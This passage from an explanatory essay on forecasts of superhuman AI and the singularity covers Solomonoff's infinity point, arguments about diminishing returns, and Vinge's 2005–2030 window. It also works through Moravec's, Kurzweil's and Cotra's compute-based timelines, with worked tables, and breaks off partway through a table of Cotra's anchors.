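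Solomonoff wrote that "infinity is a bit high", but that a hundredfold increase in those eleven years seemed very likely. The 2036 date also depends on the software being ready by the time the hardware is cheap enough. He put the general theory of problem solving 1 to 50 years away, with 2 to 25 much more likely. If it took the full 50 years, the infinity point would move to the 2060s or 2070s.

A further assumption is that ten thousand copies of one machine would do the work of ten thousand scientists. A commenter on the forum post *Rebooting the singularity* objected that human researchers bring different ideas and training, whereas copies of an AI system are identical. Solomonoff, by contrast, had argued in an afterthought to the paper that the parts of one large machine would communicate far better than separate people can, so a machine *n* times larger would do much more than *n* times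 the science. Nobody could test either view in 1985, and how much AI speeds up AI research was still disputed in November 2026.

### If the doublings shorten by less, or ideas get harder to find

The four-year limit in Yudkowsky's chip example depends heavily on each doubling taking half as long as the last. If the first doubling takes two years and each later one takes a fraction r as long as the one before, they take 2/(1 − r) years in total.

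| Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for all doublings |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 years |
| 75% | 8 years |
| 90% | 20 years |
| 99% | 200 years |
| 100% | No limit |

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states that growth in steps has a singularity only if the lengths of the steps add up to a finite time while the gains add up without limit. Steps that keep getting shorter don't guarantee this. If the second doubling takes half as long as the first, the third takes a third as long as the first, the fourth a quarter, and so on, the total time has no limit, so growth never reaches infinity at a finite date.

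Growth can be very fast even if ability never becomes infinite in a finite time. In the example with halves, thirds and quarters, ability doubles ten times, growing about a thousandfold, in just under six years, compared with twenty years for steady doubling. For forecasting when machines will overtake people, the first ten doublings therefore matter more than whether the series converges.

Ideas may also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues reported in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Spread over about twenty doublings, that is roughly 15% more research for each doubling than for the one before. Solomonoff didn't allow for this, but his equations can easily be changed so that each doubling of computing power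 per dollar requires more research than the last. The results on his 10% budget are as follows.

| Extra research needed for each new doubling | Infinity point |
|---|---|
| None | 11 years |
| 15% | About 15 years |
| 41% | About 26 years |
| 100% | Never |

In the last case, computing still gets cheaper, but the doubling time settles at about 5.3 years. So harder ideas can prevent the explosion, but the historical trend in chips would delay it by only a few years if everything else in the model held. That is a big assumption, because a physical limit on chips or a shortage of factories would stop the growth no matter how many researchers there were.

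### Diminishing returns and Chalmers's reply

An AI system could keep improving itself forever without getting very far. Walsh (2016), in *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, gave the simplest case, in which a machine improves by half its original ability, then a quarter, then an eighth, so that its ability approaches twice the original but never exceeds it. He thought most AI systems had shown this pattern, with easy gains early and great difficulty later. He also cited the "complexity brake" proposed by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, the idea that problems get harder as understanding advances. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, noted that he had made similar arguments, but after weighing them against the evidence for an intelligence explosion, he still leaned towards expecting one.

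In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) placed the burden of proof on those who claim that self-improving machines will quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than the average human. This hypothesis requires growth to accelerate for a long time, which is an extraordinary claim, and he argued that its defenders, Chalmers and Bostrom in particular, had not supported it. One of his reasons for doubt is that good ideas become harder to find.

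Chalmers had tried to make the argument rest on weaker assumptions than Good's version. To get from human-level AI to something better, he assumed only that people build the first AI by a method they can extend, such as programming or training. Having children also produces human-level minds, but parents can't extend that method to make superhuman ones. To get from there to superintelligence, he assumed that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% better than the one before, capability is more than ten times the original after 25 generations. But if the gains shrink from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, progress levels off about 21% above the starting point.

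Chalmers thought returns were more likely to increase than diminish. He argued that the difference in ability between Turing and an average person is fairly small, yet Turing designed a computer and the average person designs nothing important. This is suggestive, but it compares people who faced the same problems. It doesn't show what happens to Turing's successors once they have used up the easier ideas, which is what worries Thorstad.

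His fallback position was that a limited gain in intelligence, combined with a large gain in speed, would still have some of the effects of an explosion. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, a follow-up to Chalmers's paper, Hutter (2012) distinguished an explosion of speed from an explosion of intelligence, much as Vinge had distinguished merely fast minds from more intelligent ones. Solomonoff's infinity is closer to an explosion of speed, because he counted ever more researchers of human ability. Only his afterthought about cooperation allowed for anything more intelligent.

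Chalmers was much more cautious about dates than Good. He expected human-level AI within centuries, and thought the steps from there to superintelligence would take decades, not months. Diminishing returns mainly affect those later steps. Walsh denied that AI would improve itself at a runaway pace after becoming superhuman, but he didn't deny that it would become superhuman. People could build a machine somewhat better than themselves even if that machine then found little to improve.

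## Vinge's forecast of superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030

Vernor Vinge accepted Good's argument that machines able to design better machines would set off runaway improvement, but thought Good had not pursued its most disturbing consequence, that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. At a NASA symposium in March 1993, Vinge predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Good had expected it to come from one kind of machine, but Vinge described several possible routes and thought any of them might come first.

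### The window and the hardware trend

Vinge's "within thirty years" meant by 2023. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. A forecast that always lies thirty years ahead can never be proved wrong, so Vinge also gave specific years, writing that he would "be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030". The upper limit is seven years after 2023.

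Vinge based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level machines before computers were as powerful as a brain, and experts disagreed widely about how far off that was. In August 1992 the supercomputer maker Thinking Machines held a workshop on how to build a machine that thinks, and Vinge reported three opinions from it. The table gives dates for the first and last, calculated on the assumption that computing power doubles every 18 months to two years.

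| Opinion at the workshop | Distance from the brain's power | Date of equality |
|---|---|---|
| One minority | At most a factor of 1,000 | 2007–2012 or earlier |
| The majority, following Hans Moravec | 10 to 40 years | 2002–2032 |
| Another minority | Up to a factor of ten billion | As late as 2042–2058 |

Vinge's range of 2005 to 2030 is almost the same as the majority's range for hardware alone, so it leaves little time for developing the software. Yet he expected the software to need many false starts, and concluded that self-aware machines would probably arrive only after computers were substantially more powerful than brains. His forecast therefore makes sense only if the hardware came well before the end of the majority's range.

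In April 2005, Vinge (2005) warned a conference of USENIX, an association of computing professionals, against this kind of reasoning: "Don't buy a trend extrapolation, however sophisticated". He advised the audience to write several scenarios and watch for signs of each. In three of his own scenarios, hardware progress collapsed, levelled off or continued, and only the last led to a singularity. He still kept his forecast of 2005 to 2030, because he considered this the most likely scenario without a disaster.

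### Four paths and the case for amplifying people

The 1993 essay lists four ways in which superhuman intelligence might arise:

1. Engineers develop computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
2. A large computer network, together with its users, "wakes up" as a superhuman being.
3. People and computers become so closely connected that the users count as superhuman.
4. Biologists find ways to improve the human brain itself.

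Vinge counted the second and third as intelligence amplification, which he expected to be easier than pure AI because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a mind. He mentioned two possible precedents from biology. Graham Cairns-Smith had speculated that life began as an addition to growing crystals, and Lynn Margulis had argued that partnerships between organisms are a major force in evolution. Amplification also had a market from the start, since people would buy portable computers whether or not they cared about superhuman intelligence.

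One project Vinge suggested was to let teams of people and computers enter chess tournaments. The world champion Garry Kasparov later promoted such matches, and for some years a good team could beat a program playing alone. Chess programs then became so strong that a human partner now adds almost nothing, so the early advantage of starting from a human mind didn't last. By 2010 Vinge saw a similar limit on networks of people, because there would only ever be a few billion humans, while machines had much more room to grow.

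His comparison also assumed that AI researchers would have to work out "what we really are" before building a mind. The builders of today's leading systems never worked this out. They trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data, and many abilities appeared that nobody had designed individually. In notes written in 2003, Vinge had already hoped that biological models might make it possible to teach machines, or to let them develop as embryos do (*Technological Singularity*, Vinge, 2013). AI has since proved easier than he expected and has advanced further than the approaches he thought more promising.

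### Whether several paths bring the date forward

In notes for a talk to AI researchers, Vinge (2010) called the range of projects that could lead to a singularity "one of the strongest arguments" for it. He estimated that hundreds of thousands of serious researchers were involved, many of them without knowing it.

The effect of having more paths depends on whether they succeed or fail independently. Suppose each of the four has a 20% chance of success by some date. If they are independent, the chance that all four fail is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 41%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 59%. If they all succeed or all fail together, that chance is 20%. Between these extremes, the paths might share a requirement, such as cheap computing, and be independent once it is met. Each path has a 20% chance overall in every row below.

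| Relation between the paths | Chance that at least one succeeds |
|---|---|
| Independent | 59% |
| Shared requirement has a 50% chance; each path then has 40% | 44% |
| Shared requirement has a 25% chance; each path then has 80% | 25% |
| Stand or fall together | 20% |

Having several independent paths also brings the expected date forward. Suppose forecasters expect each of the four paths to succeed around 2040, with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of ten years. The median date for the first success is about 2030. The shift is larger when the individual dates are less certain, but it disappears if the same causes delay all four paths.

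Vinge's paths depend on many of the same things. In 1993 he wrote that the first three depended on better hardware, and in 2003 he added that biological enhancement did too, indirectly. A nuclear war would stop them all. Progress on one path can also help another. If AI speeds up brain research, for instance, biological enhancement may succeed soon after AI does, but the first success won't come any earlier as a result.

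Some obstacles would block only certain paths to superhuman intelligence. The philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose had argued against the possibility of thinking machines. If they were right, AI would fail, but biologists might still improve human brains. In *Signs of the Singularity* (2008), Vinge gave a similar answer to the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who had suggested that computation may be the wrong way to describe what brains do. Vinge admitted that this could be fatal to some of the research, but pointed out that work towards a singularity covered much more than formal computation.

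The number of paths is also somewhat arbitrary. Vinge listed five in 2008, having added "Digital Gaia", a worldwide mesh of tiny processors built into ordinary objects. In 2010 he listed four again, this time without biological enhancement. A fifth independent path at 20% would raise the total probability from 59% to 67%, so a forecaster can raise it by dividing the same research into more paths. The paths don't all lead to the same event either. In a September 2005 talk, Vinge (2005) described humanity as a whole as "already a greater-than-human source of wisdom", and by that standard a superhuman network existed long before computers.

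The right figure for 1993 was probably somewhere in the middle of the table, because the paths shared their hardware but faced different scientific problems. By 2026 AI was so far ahead that the other paths added little to the chance of success by 2030. If AI still had a 20% chance and the other three had 1% each, the chance that at least one would succeed would be 22%, even if all four were fully independent.

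### Which path seemed to be ahead

The range of paths was more valuable when nobody could tell which would lead, and Vinge's own view kept changing.

| Year | Vinge's view of the paths |
|---|---|
| 1993 | The internet is advancing fastest and may get there first |
| 2007 | People, networks and databases working together are the most intriguing trend |
| 2009 | Networks of embedded processors are doing very well; pure AI "has been in eclipse" |
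| 2010 | People plus the internet are already changing human thought; Digital Gaia is a clear, credible path |

The 2007 view comes from Reason's *Superhuman Imagination*, an interview in which Vinge said that the most likely path could change "again and again". The 2009 remark comes from *Vernor Vinge Norwescon 33 Interview* (McCauley, 2009), in which Vinge also said that the next decade's supercomputers might produce interesting surprises in AI. Three years later, a neural network won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin, and the present wave of AI began. Vinge hadn't predicted this, but his forecast had the advantage of allowing for it because it didn't depend on one technology.

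In 2010 Vinge said that the singularity was still on schedule. He thought hardware was keeping to Moravec's projections, and that the clearest progress in AI was that computer models and statistical methods had taken over the sciences. He expected the next few years of work on self-driving cars and machine translation to be "profoundly interesting". By then he had also added a condition, telling McCauley that his dates assumed no catastrophe such as nuclear war, so a nuclear war before 2030 would leave the forecast untested.

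### Signs that it was coming, and signs that it was not

Vinge expected people to notice several changes as the singularity approached. Automation would take over increasingly high-level work, leaving the truly productive jobs to a shrinking elite and eventually causing the mass unemployment that people had often wrongly predicted. New ideas would spread faster. When he began writing, an idea might take decades to enter the general culture. By 1993 he thought it took about eighteen months, though he admitted he might just be losing his imagination with age. The singularity itself would become a common topic.

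Vinge also considered what signs would suggest that superhuman intelligence was not coming. If single neurons did far more computing than most scientists believed, machines would remain too far behind the brain to catch up. Engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips, and hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s. People would have excellent electronics, but no superhuman intelligence would ever emerge.

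By 2003 Vinge thought he had left out the strongest objection, that engineers might build hardware as powerful as a brain but never learn to organise it. He summed up this danger in a half-serious law, "Murphy's Counterpoint to Moore's Law", under which the best possible software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power. Each tenfold increase in power would then add the same amount of usefulness.

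Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, described how the singularity would fail to happen. Software projects would fail so badly that no amount of money could hide the failures. Customers would stop buying faster chips they could not use, and manufacturers would slow down even though physics allowed further progress. He pictured elderly nerds in 2040 wandering around old people's homes and asking where the singularity was.

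The half-serious law is less discouraging than this story. If hardware power grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so software would keep improving at a steady pace. Progress would stop only if customers found the steady gains too small to pay for. Falling demand for computing would therefore be the best early warning of a halt.

### The surprise and the opaque wall

Vinge thought the final trigger would probably surprise even the researchers who caused it, however many signs people had noticed. He imagined one of them protesting, "We were just tweaking some parameters". In his 2008 essay, which Gizmodo quoted, an experiment finally works and transforms the world within hours. He took this possibility seriously because malicious programs such as the Slammer worm had spread across the internet extremely fast, and because early humans had changed their surroundings far faster than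 other animals could.

Neither comparison supports a transition in hours very well. Slammer spread by copying a finished program onto existing computers, which required no invention. The rise of humans took many thousands of years and looks sudden only compared with ordinary evolution. In *I Am a Robot* (2008), Brooks expected machines to become more intelligent gradually, generation by generation, making the singularity a period rather than an event. He strongly suspected that truly human-like AI would not come before 2030.

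In his 2003 notes, Vinge allowed for a slow transition lasting decades, perhaps more than a century. If one began in 2025, it would start within his forecast window but end long after 2030. He compared the onset of a sudden transition to an avalanche. Skiers can see that a slope is dangerous without knowing when the snow will slide. Similarly, his signs could justify expecting the transition soon, but they could not be used to predict the year.

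Vinge treated what would happen after superhuman intelligence arrived as a separate mystery. He wrote that science fiction writers had begun to feel "an opaque wall across the future". In a 1983 magazine article, he had already complained that realistic stories set more than a century ahead needed an intervening nuclear war to hold back progress enough for readers to understand the world. He later explained that once something more intelligent than people was inventing things, the results would be in some sense unknowable.

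Vinge was consistent in giving a 25-year window for superhuman intelligence while refusing to describe the world after it, because people can estimate when something will happen without knowing what will follow, as the example of chess ratings showed. In 2010 he said people knew no more than before about the world after the singularity, but perhaps knew more about the years leading up to it. Not knowing what that world will be like does affect forecasts of later events. If superhuman minds arrive in 2030, Vinge's reasoning gives no basis for saying whether some further invention will take them a week or a century.

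### The signs in late 2026

The signs of failure have mostly not appeared. The speed of individual processors stopped rising quickly around 2005, roughly when Vinge had said to look, but because of heat rather than the difficulty of design. Manufacturers put more processors side by side, and total computing power kept growing. Demand for computing has not fallen either. Fortune reported in October that Amazon alone planned about $220 billion of capital spending for 2026, much of it for computing.

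Large software projects have become easier. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described how one engineer, supervising the AI system Claude, moved a program of about 535,000 lines into another programming language in 11 days. A rewrite is a favourable case, because the old program shows exactly what the new one should do. In his USENIX talk, Vinge was more concerned with "Mongo projects", his term for very large projects with vague specifications that customers can't state in advance. But he also said that programming might come to resemble training, teaching or evolution, and engineers now make the leading AI systems by training them. In 2003 he had named progress with such biological methods among the most important trends to watch.

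The signs that superhuman intelligence is approaching are more mixed. Revelio Labs, a firm that tracks employment, reported in October 2026 that call centres worldwide employed 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who moved on found other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. This is displacement, but not yet the lasting unemployment Vinge predicted. But automation has reached much higher-level work, including mathematical research. Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff found in *Early Career Researcher Responses to AI in Math* (October 2026) that about 70% of the young mathematicians who answered thought their chances of staying in the field had recently fallen.

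The signs of approach would also appear if AI became extremely useful and then levelled off just short of surpassing people, so they can't settle whether the forecast will come true. The absence of the signs of failure is better evidence, because Vinge described those signs as consequences of particular obstacles, and the one he feared most, the inability to organise powerful hardware, has not stopped progress.

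Vinge died in March 2024, as Pesce recorded in *VALE*, a podcast tribute. Four years remain in his forecast window. In 2010 he described the coming minds as surpassing humans "in every intellectual and creative dimension", and no publicly available system does that yet. By that standard, a machine that outdid people at everything except writing novels would still fall short. A superhuman network of people and computers would be even harder to judge, and Vinge conceded in 2008 that on this path people might go on arguing about whether the singularity had happened.

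## Forecasts by Moravec, Kurzweil and Cotra from the brain's computing power

Vinge's dates relied on the view of Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, that computers would match the brain's power within 10 to 40 years. Moravec, Kurzweil and the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra all estimated how much computing a human brain does and how fast computing was getting cheaper, then calculated the year when that much computing would be affordable. This gives a date for the hardware, but a forecast of machine intelligence also requires an assumption about how soon the software will follow.

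### Moravec's calculation from the retina

Scientists understand the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, better than most of the brain, and robot-vision programs do similar work. Moravec therefore used it to convert nerve tissue into computer instructions. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, reasoned as follows:

1. The retina looks for edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second, which makes ten million detections a second.
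2. A good vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions a second.
3. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, so matching the brain takes 100 trillion (10¹⁴) instructions a second.

Scaling up from the retina to the brain is the weakest part of Moravec's estimate. He compared their volumes, but he could have compared their neuron counts. By his own figures, the retina has 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of 1,000, which would lower his estimate a hundredfold. He preferred volume because neurons in the brain tend to be larger. Either way, he had to assume that the rest of the brain computes roughly as the retina does.

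Moravec checked the result against Deep Blue, whose power was roughly equivalent to three trillion instructions a second, a thirtieth of his estimate for the brain. He thought Garry Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, which would explain why the two were so evenly matched. But nobody had measured that fraction, and a different estimate of the brain's power would have fit equally well with a different fraction.

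Moravec's estimate is for efficient programs that do the same job as groups of about a thousand neurons, not for brain emulation. It allows each neuron 1,000 instructions a second, which he thought was probably too few to simulate a real one.

The largest supercomputers of 1998 were already within a factor of a hundred of Moravec's figure of 100 trillion instructions a second. But he doubted that anyone would tie up a twenty-million-dollar machine to imitate one person "when millions of inexpensive original-model humans are available". He expected machines with human abilities to make economic sense when their hardware cost about $1,000. *Rise of the Robots* mentions a new $1,600 Apple laptop that could do more than 500 million instructions a second, so $1,000 bought about 300 million. Reaching 100 trillion for the same price would take about 18 more doublings, so the date depends on how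 long each doubling takes.

| Time for computing per dollar to double | $1,000 buys a brain's worth, counting from 1999 |
|---|---|
| 1 year | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2026 |
| 2 years | 2036 |

Moravec believed the doubling time had shrunk from two years to one over the previous decades, and forecast that the hardware would arrive in the 2020s, which was about right. In October 2022 Nvidia began selling a $1,599 graphics card that does about 80 trillion arithmetic operations a second, or 50 trillion per $1,000, half of what he thought was needed to match the brain. He allowed considerably more time for the rest of the work. In the article about the laptop, he expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

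Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, described how his forecasts had changed since the 1970s.

| When he made the estimate | Operations a second for a brain | Machine he had in mind | When it would exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A project on the scale of Apollo | About 1984 |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with the effort that weapons laboratories make | About 2000 |
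| Mid-1980s | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | 2020 to 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

These estimates of the brain's computing power rose a hundredfold, but that accounts for only part of the delay. Moravec also stopped expecting anyone to pay for an expensive machine. He was wrong about this, as companies now spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training a single AI system. In his own article, he expected big computers "at the factory" to learn from large amounts of data, and their owners to copy the results into many cheaper machines. That can justify the expense, because the cost can be spread over a million copies and doesn't have to compete with the wages of one person.

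### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil used the same method but assumed that the brain has more computing power and that computing prices fall faster. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) estimated that one brain does 10¹⁶ calculations a second, a hundred times Moravec's figure. Ten billion brains, rounding the human population up generously, would do 10²⁶ calculations a second. In Edge's *The Intelligent Universe*, he called this total "for all practical purposes, fixed", so machines only have to keep improving to overtake it.

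He also argued that the improvement would speed up. Better computers help people learn how to build computers, and if that were all, computing power would grow exponentially. But the money that people spend on computing grows exponentially too, so the growth rate itself rises. By his count, computing power took three years to double in the early 1900s, two years around 1950 and only one year by 2005. He fitted a formula to the data:

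calculations a second for $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

For 2023 the exponent is 6 × 3.4^1.23 − 11, or about 16, which corresponds to one brain's computing power for $1,000. The formula also gives one brain's computing power for a cent in 2037 and that of all human brains for $1,000 in 2049.

Kurzweil rejected equations that reach infinity at a finite date, like von Foerster's, because he found infinite knowledge hard to imagine in a world with finite matter and energy. His own curve is finite in every year, so he had to pick thresholds to get dates from it.

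Kurzweil chose 2029 for human-level AI, six years after the formula's date for the hardware. He expected the software to come from studying the brain. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reports that he believed the resolution of brain scans and the size of brain databases were both doubling about once a year, and that working models of the brain would follow closely. He concluded that computers would pass the Turing test by the end of the 2020s, meaning that a person conversing with them by text could not tell them from people.

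Kurzweil chose 2045 as the date of the singularity, when people would merge with their machines. (The forecasts for human–machine hybrids cover the devices this would need.) He expected the machine intelligence built that year to be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence. He multiplied the computing power that $1,000 would buy by a billion, because he put yearly spending on computing at about a trillion dollars. But his formula gives a factor of about 25 million for 2045 and doesn't reach a billion until about 2049.

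The 2045 date depends on how much computing power the singularity is defined to require, not on any feature of the curve. By the same formula, a trillion dollars buys as much computing power as all human brains together in about 2026, so someone who defined the singularity as the moment when machines match that total would have chosen that year. Requiring a thousand times as much would have given a date between the two.

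Prices have also fallen more slowly than Kurzweil expected. In 2022 the Nvidia card gave about 1/200 as much computing per dollar as the formula predicts for 2023, which put computing about seven years behind his curve. Even with the lower-precision arithmetic that many AI systems use, the card fell short by a factor of more than ten.

### What a thousandfold error does to the date

Nobody knows to within a factor of a thousand how much computing a brain does. Kurzweil, for example, estimates that simulating the important behaviour of every neuron and connection would take about 10¹⁹ calculations a second. By his formula, $1,000 would buy that much computing in 2031, compared with 2023 for simulating only the overall function of each brain region.

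At a discussion recorded in *Information Technology Symposium* (2000), the critic Edward Rothstein suggested that the brain might be many orders of magnitude more intricate than Kurzweil thought. Kurzweil answered that it hardly mattered, because a thousandfold error would delay his forecast by nine years, a millionfold error by seventeen, and a billionfold error by twenty-six. The table compares delays under the formula he published five years later with those under steady growth.

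| Brain needs more computing by a factor of | Delay, Kurzweil's 2005 formula | Delay, doubling every year | Delay, doubling every 2.5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| A thousand | 9 years | 10 years | 25 years |
| A million | 16 years | 20 years | 50 years |
| A billion | 24 years | 30 years | 75 years |

A thousandfold increase takes about ten doublings, so the delay is ten times the doubling time. Kurzweil's reply therefore depends on fast growth. If computing per dollar doubles only every two and a half years, as Cotra later assumed, an error that matters little at Kurzweil's growth rate would delay the hardware by about 25 years. If he had instead overestimated the brain's computing power by as much, the hardware would arrive earlier by a similar amount. With Moravec's figure of 10¹⁴, Kurzweil's formula gives 2017.

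### Kurzweil's record and his bet with Kapor

Kurzweil repeated both dates in *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), nineteen years after publishing them together. Most forecasters in this field have changed their dates at least once, which makes his consistency unusual. It is not evidence that he is right, especially as prices have not followed his formula.

Kurzweil often cites the record of his earlier predictions. In 2010 he graded 147 predictions he had made in the 1990s about 2009, and judged 86% of them entirely or essentially correct. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, asked volunteers to grade the 2009 predictions independently, and they rated about 42% true or weakly true. When Armstrong repeated the exercise for Kurzweil's predictions about 2019, the volunteers judged more than half simply false. Part of the gap probably comes from how generously the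 graders read predictions about technologies that existed by the target date but that few people used, and the volunteers had less reason than Kurzweil to be generous. Their verdict on 2019 suggests that Kurzweil tends to expect things too early, though most of the predictions concerned everyday products, which differ in kind from the arrival of human-level AI.

A bet will test the forecast for 2029 more clearly. In *Bet 1*, Kapor and Kurzweil (2002) staked $20,000 on whether a computer would pass the Turing test by that year. Mitchell Kapor, the software entrepreneur who founded Lotus, bet that none would. The money goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if he wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

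Kurzweil (2002), in *A wager on the Turing test*, set out much stricter rules than most later tests have used. In each trial, three judges interview one computer and three people by text, for two hours each, making 24 hours of interviews. The computer must then do two things:

- It must convince at least two of the three judges that it is human.
- When the judges rank all four candidates from least to most human, its median rank must equal or beat that of at least two of the three people.

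Even a perfect imitation could fail a trial, because judges who could not tell the computer from a person would rank it at random and would sometimes place it below two of the people by chance. The rules also require the judges and the human candidates to have no brain implants or genetic enhancement beyond the level of 2001, and forbid them to use outside computers, so a hybrid intelligence could not take part as a human.

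Others have announced passes on easier versions of the test, as in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman fooled some judges in short conversations. According to *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014), Kurzweil found the chatbot lacking, did not concede or claim anything because of it, and expected a long period of dubious claims. The bet was still undecided in September 2025, when forecasters answering Metaculus' *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) gave Kurzweil an 85% chance of winning. Any member of the committee that runs the test can call an early session by raising the money for it; otherwise, the final session takes place in 2029.

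A win for Kurzweil would support his date for the Turing test but would not show that machines had overtaken people. A computer far better than people at mathematics would have to hide its ability in order to pass. A system could also do most scientific work better than any scientist and still be identified as a machine during two hours of small talk.

### The complexity brake

Paul Allen's "complexity brake", discussed earlier as a reason to doubt an intelligence explosion, began as an attack on Kurzweil's dates that Allen and his colleague Mark Greaves published in MIT Technology Review in 2011. According to Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity*, they doubted that computing power would keep growing exponentially, and argued that even if it did, understanding of the brain would not keep pace. They said every improvement in brain imaging had revealed new intricacies. They compared the problem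 to simulating a bird in flight, which requires knowing how the parts of the bird work together as well as having a complete diagram of its anatomy. They thought only rare and unpredictable insights could prevent a slowdown.

Kurzweil had answered this objection in his 2005 book, in replies that *Responses to contrarianism in AI (luddites, pessimists, and victims of negativity bias)* reproduces. He said that researchers already had working models of several dozen brain regions, and that what a region does is often simpler than its neurons. He also argued that the brain's initial design can't be more complicated than the genome that holds the instructions for growing it, which he estimated contains only thirty to one hundred million bytes of information, excluding repetition. He used the genome argument again in his answer to Allen and Greaves.

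The argument from the genome limits how much there is to discover, but it doesn't show that the discovery will be quick. A short computer program can be extremely hard to find, and evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find the one that builds a brain. The argument also leaves out everything a brain learns after birth.

Neuroscientists still have no working account of the whole brain, as Allen and Greaves expected, and Kurzweil's proposed way of developing the software has not produced human-level AI. Neither side foresaw that engineers could train today's neural networks without understanding the brain, and so mostly avoid the brake that Allen and Greaves described. Kurzweil may therefore turn out to be right about 2029, even though much of his reasoning about the software was wrong.

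### Quiggin's doubts about the rest of the economy

The Australian economist John Quiggin reviewed Kurzweil's book when it came out, and republished the review on 19 October 2026 because he thought it had anticipated current arguments about AI and growth. In *The Singularity has been postponed*, Quiggin (2026) accepted that computing had advanced at an unprecedented rate but saw very little sign of similar progress elsewhere. He noted that his copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from America, as long as it would have taken by steamship in his great-grandfather's time, and that Americans were spending longer in their cars than a generation before, often travelling more slowly. He thought that nothing biotechnology had produced in recent decades compared with penicillin or the contraceptive pill, and that nanotechnology was mostly hype.

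Kurzweil answers that superior machines will make the old limits irrelevant. If people can copy their minds into computers and send them anywhere at the speed of light, the speed of cars doesn't matter. Quiggin found this unconvincing, and the reply is circular because it uses the expected result to dismiss evidence against it. Biotechnology has done better since 2005, with gene editing and mRNA vaccines, but the tiny robots Kurzweil expected to repair people from inside their bloodstreams do not exist.

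Slow progress outside computing counts much more against 2045 than against 2029. A machine can reach human-level intelligence even if services such as parcel delivery remain slow, but merging people with machines requires surgery, medical trials and new materials, which have improved far more slowly than chips. Quiggin considered the end of his review, about how demand responds to falling computer prices, the most relevant part today. Nordhaus studied the same question by looking at whether spending was shifting towards computing, and his data gave little support to an early singularity.

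### Cotra's 2020 report

Ajeya Cotra's report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), is the most developed version of the method. It estimates the computing power needed to train a mind, whereas Moravec and Kurzweil estimated what was needed to run one. Cotra chose training because people now make AI systems by training them, which takes far more computing than running the finished system for a second. "TAI" stands for transformative AI, meaning AI with at least as profound an effect on the world as the Industrial Revolution, according to a guide to the report by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. An AI could meet that definition without being superintelligent.

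Cotra measured computing in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. She estimated that a brain does about 10¹⁵ a second, which is between Moravec's figure and Kurzweil's. She thought a transformative AI would need about ten times as many, because human designs were still less efficient than the brain. She then estimated how much computing it would take to train one, using several comparisons with biology that she called anchors.

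For the lifetime anchor, Cotra assumes that an AI can learn about as efficiently as a child. A brain that does 10¹⁵ operations a second for 32 years, or about a billion seconds, does 10²⁴ in all. Cotra raised this to 10²⁸ because engineers' early designs are usually much less efficient than nature's. The adjustment was sensible, since Google trained the language model PaLM with more than 10²⁴ operations in 2022 and it did not transform the world.

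At the other extreme, under the evolution anchor, engineers would have to repeat all the computing that nervous systems have done since the first neurons appeared. Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that their average brain was like a tiny worm's.

Three further anchors start from a neural network about as powerful as a brain. The computing needed to train it is roughly

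operations per second × seconds per lesson × number of lessons

A larger network needs more training examples. Cotra called the length of each example the "effective horizon", meaning how much experience it takes to tell whether a change in the AI's behaviour was an improvement. This is almost immediate for a system that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that is learning to run a research project. Cotra considered everything from one second to several years plausible, and said that this was her largest source of uncertainty. Her last anchor, the genome anchor, is based on a network with only as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes, but with a very long effective horizon.

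The table gives Cotra's median for each anchor and the weight she put on it. The dates come from a much simpler calculation than hers. It starts with the roughly 10²³ operations used to train OpenAI's GPT-3 in 2020 and assumes that "effective" computing, which also counts better algorithms, grows by a constant factor.

| Anchor | Operations needed, with 2020 methods | Weight | Date at 2.5 times a year | Date at 10.7 times a year |
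|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 2033 | 2025 |
| Network, lessons of seconds to minutes | 10³² | 15% | 2043 | 2029 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 2046 | 2030 |
| Network, lessons of minutes to days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2049 | 2032 |
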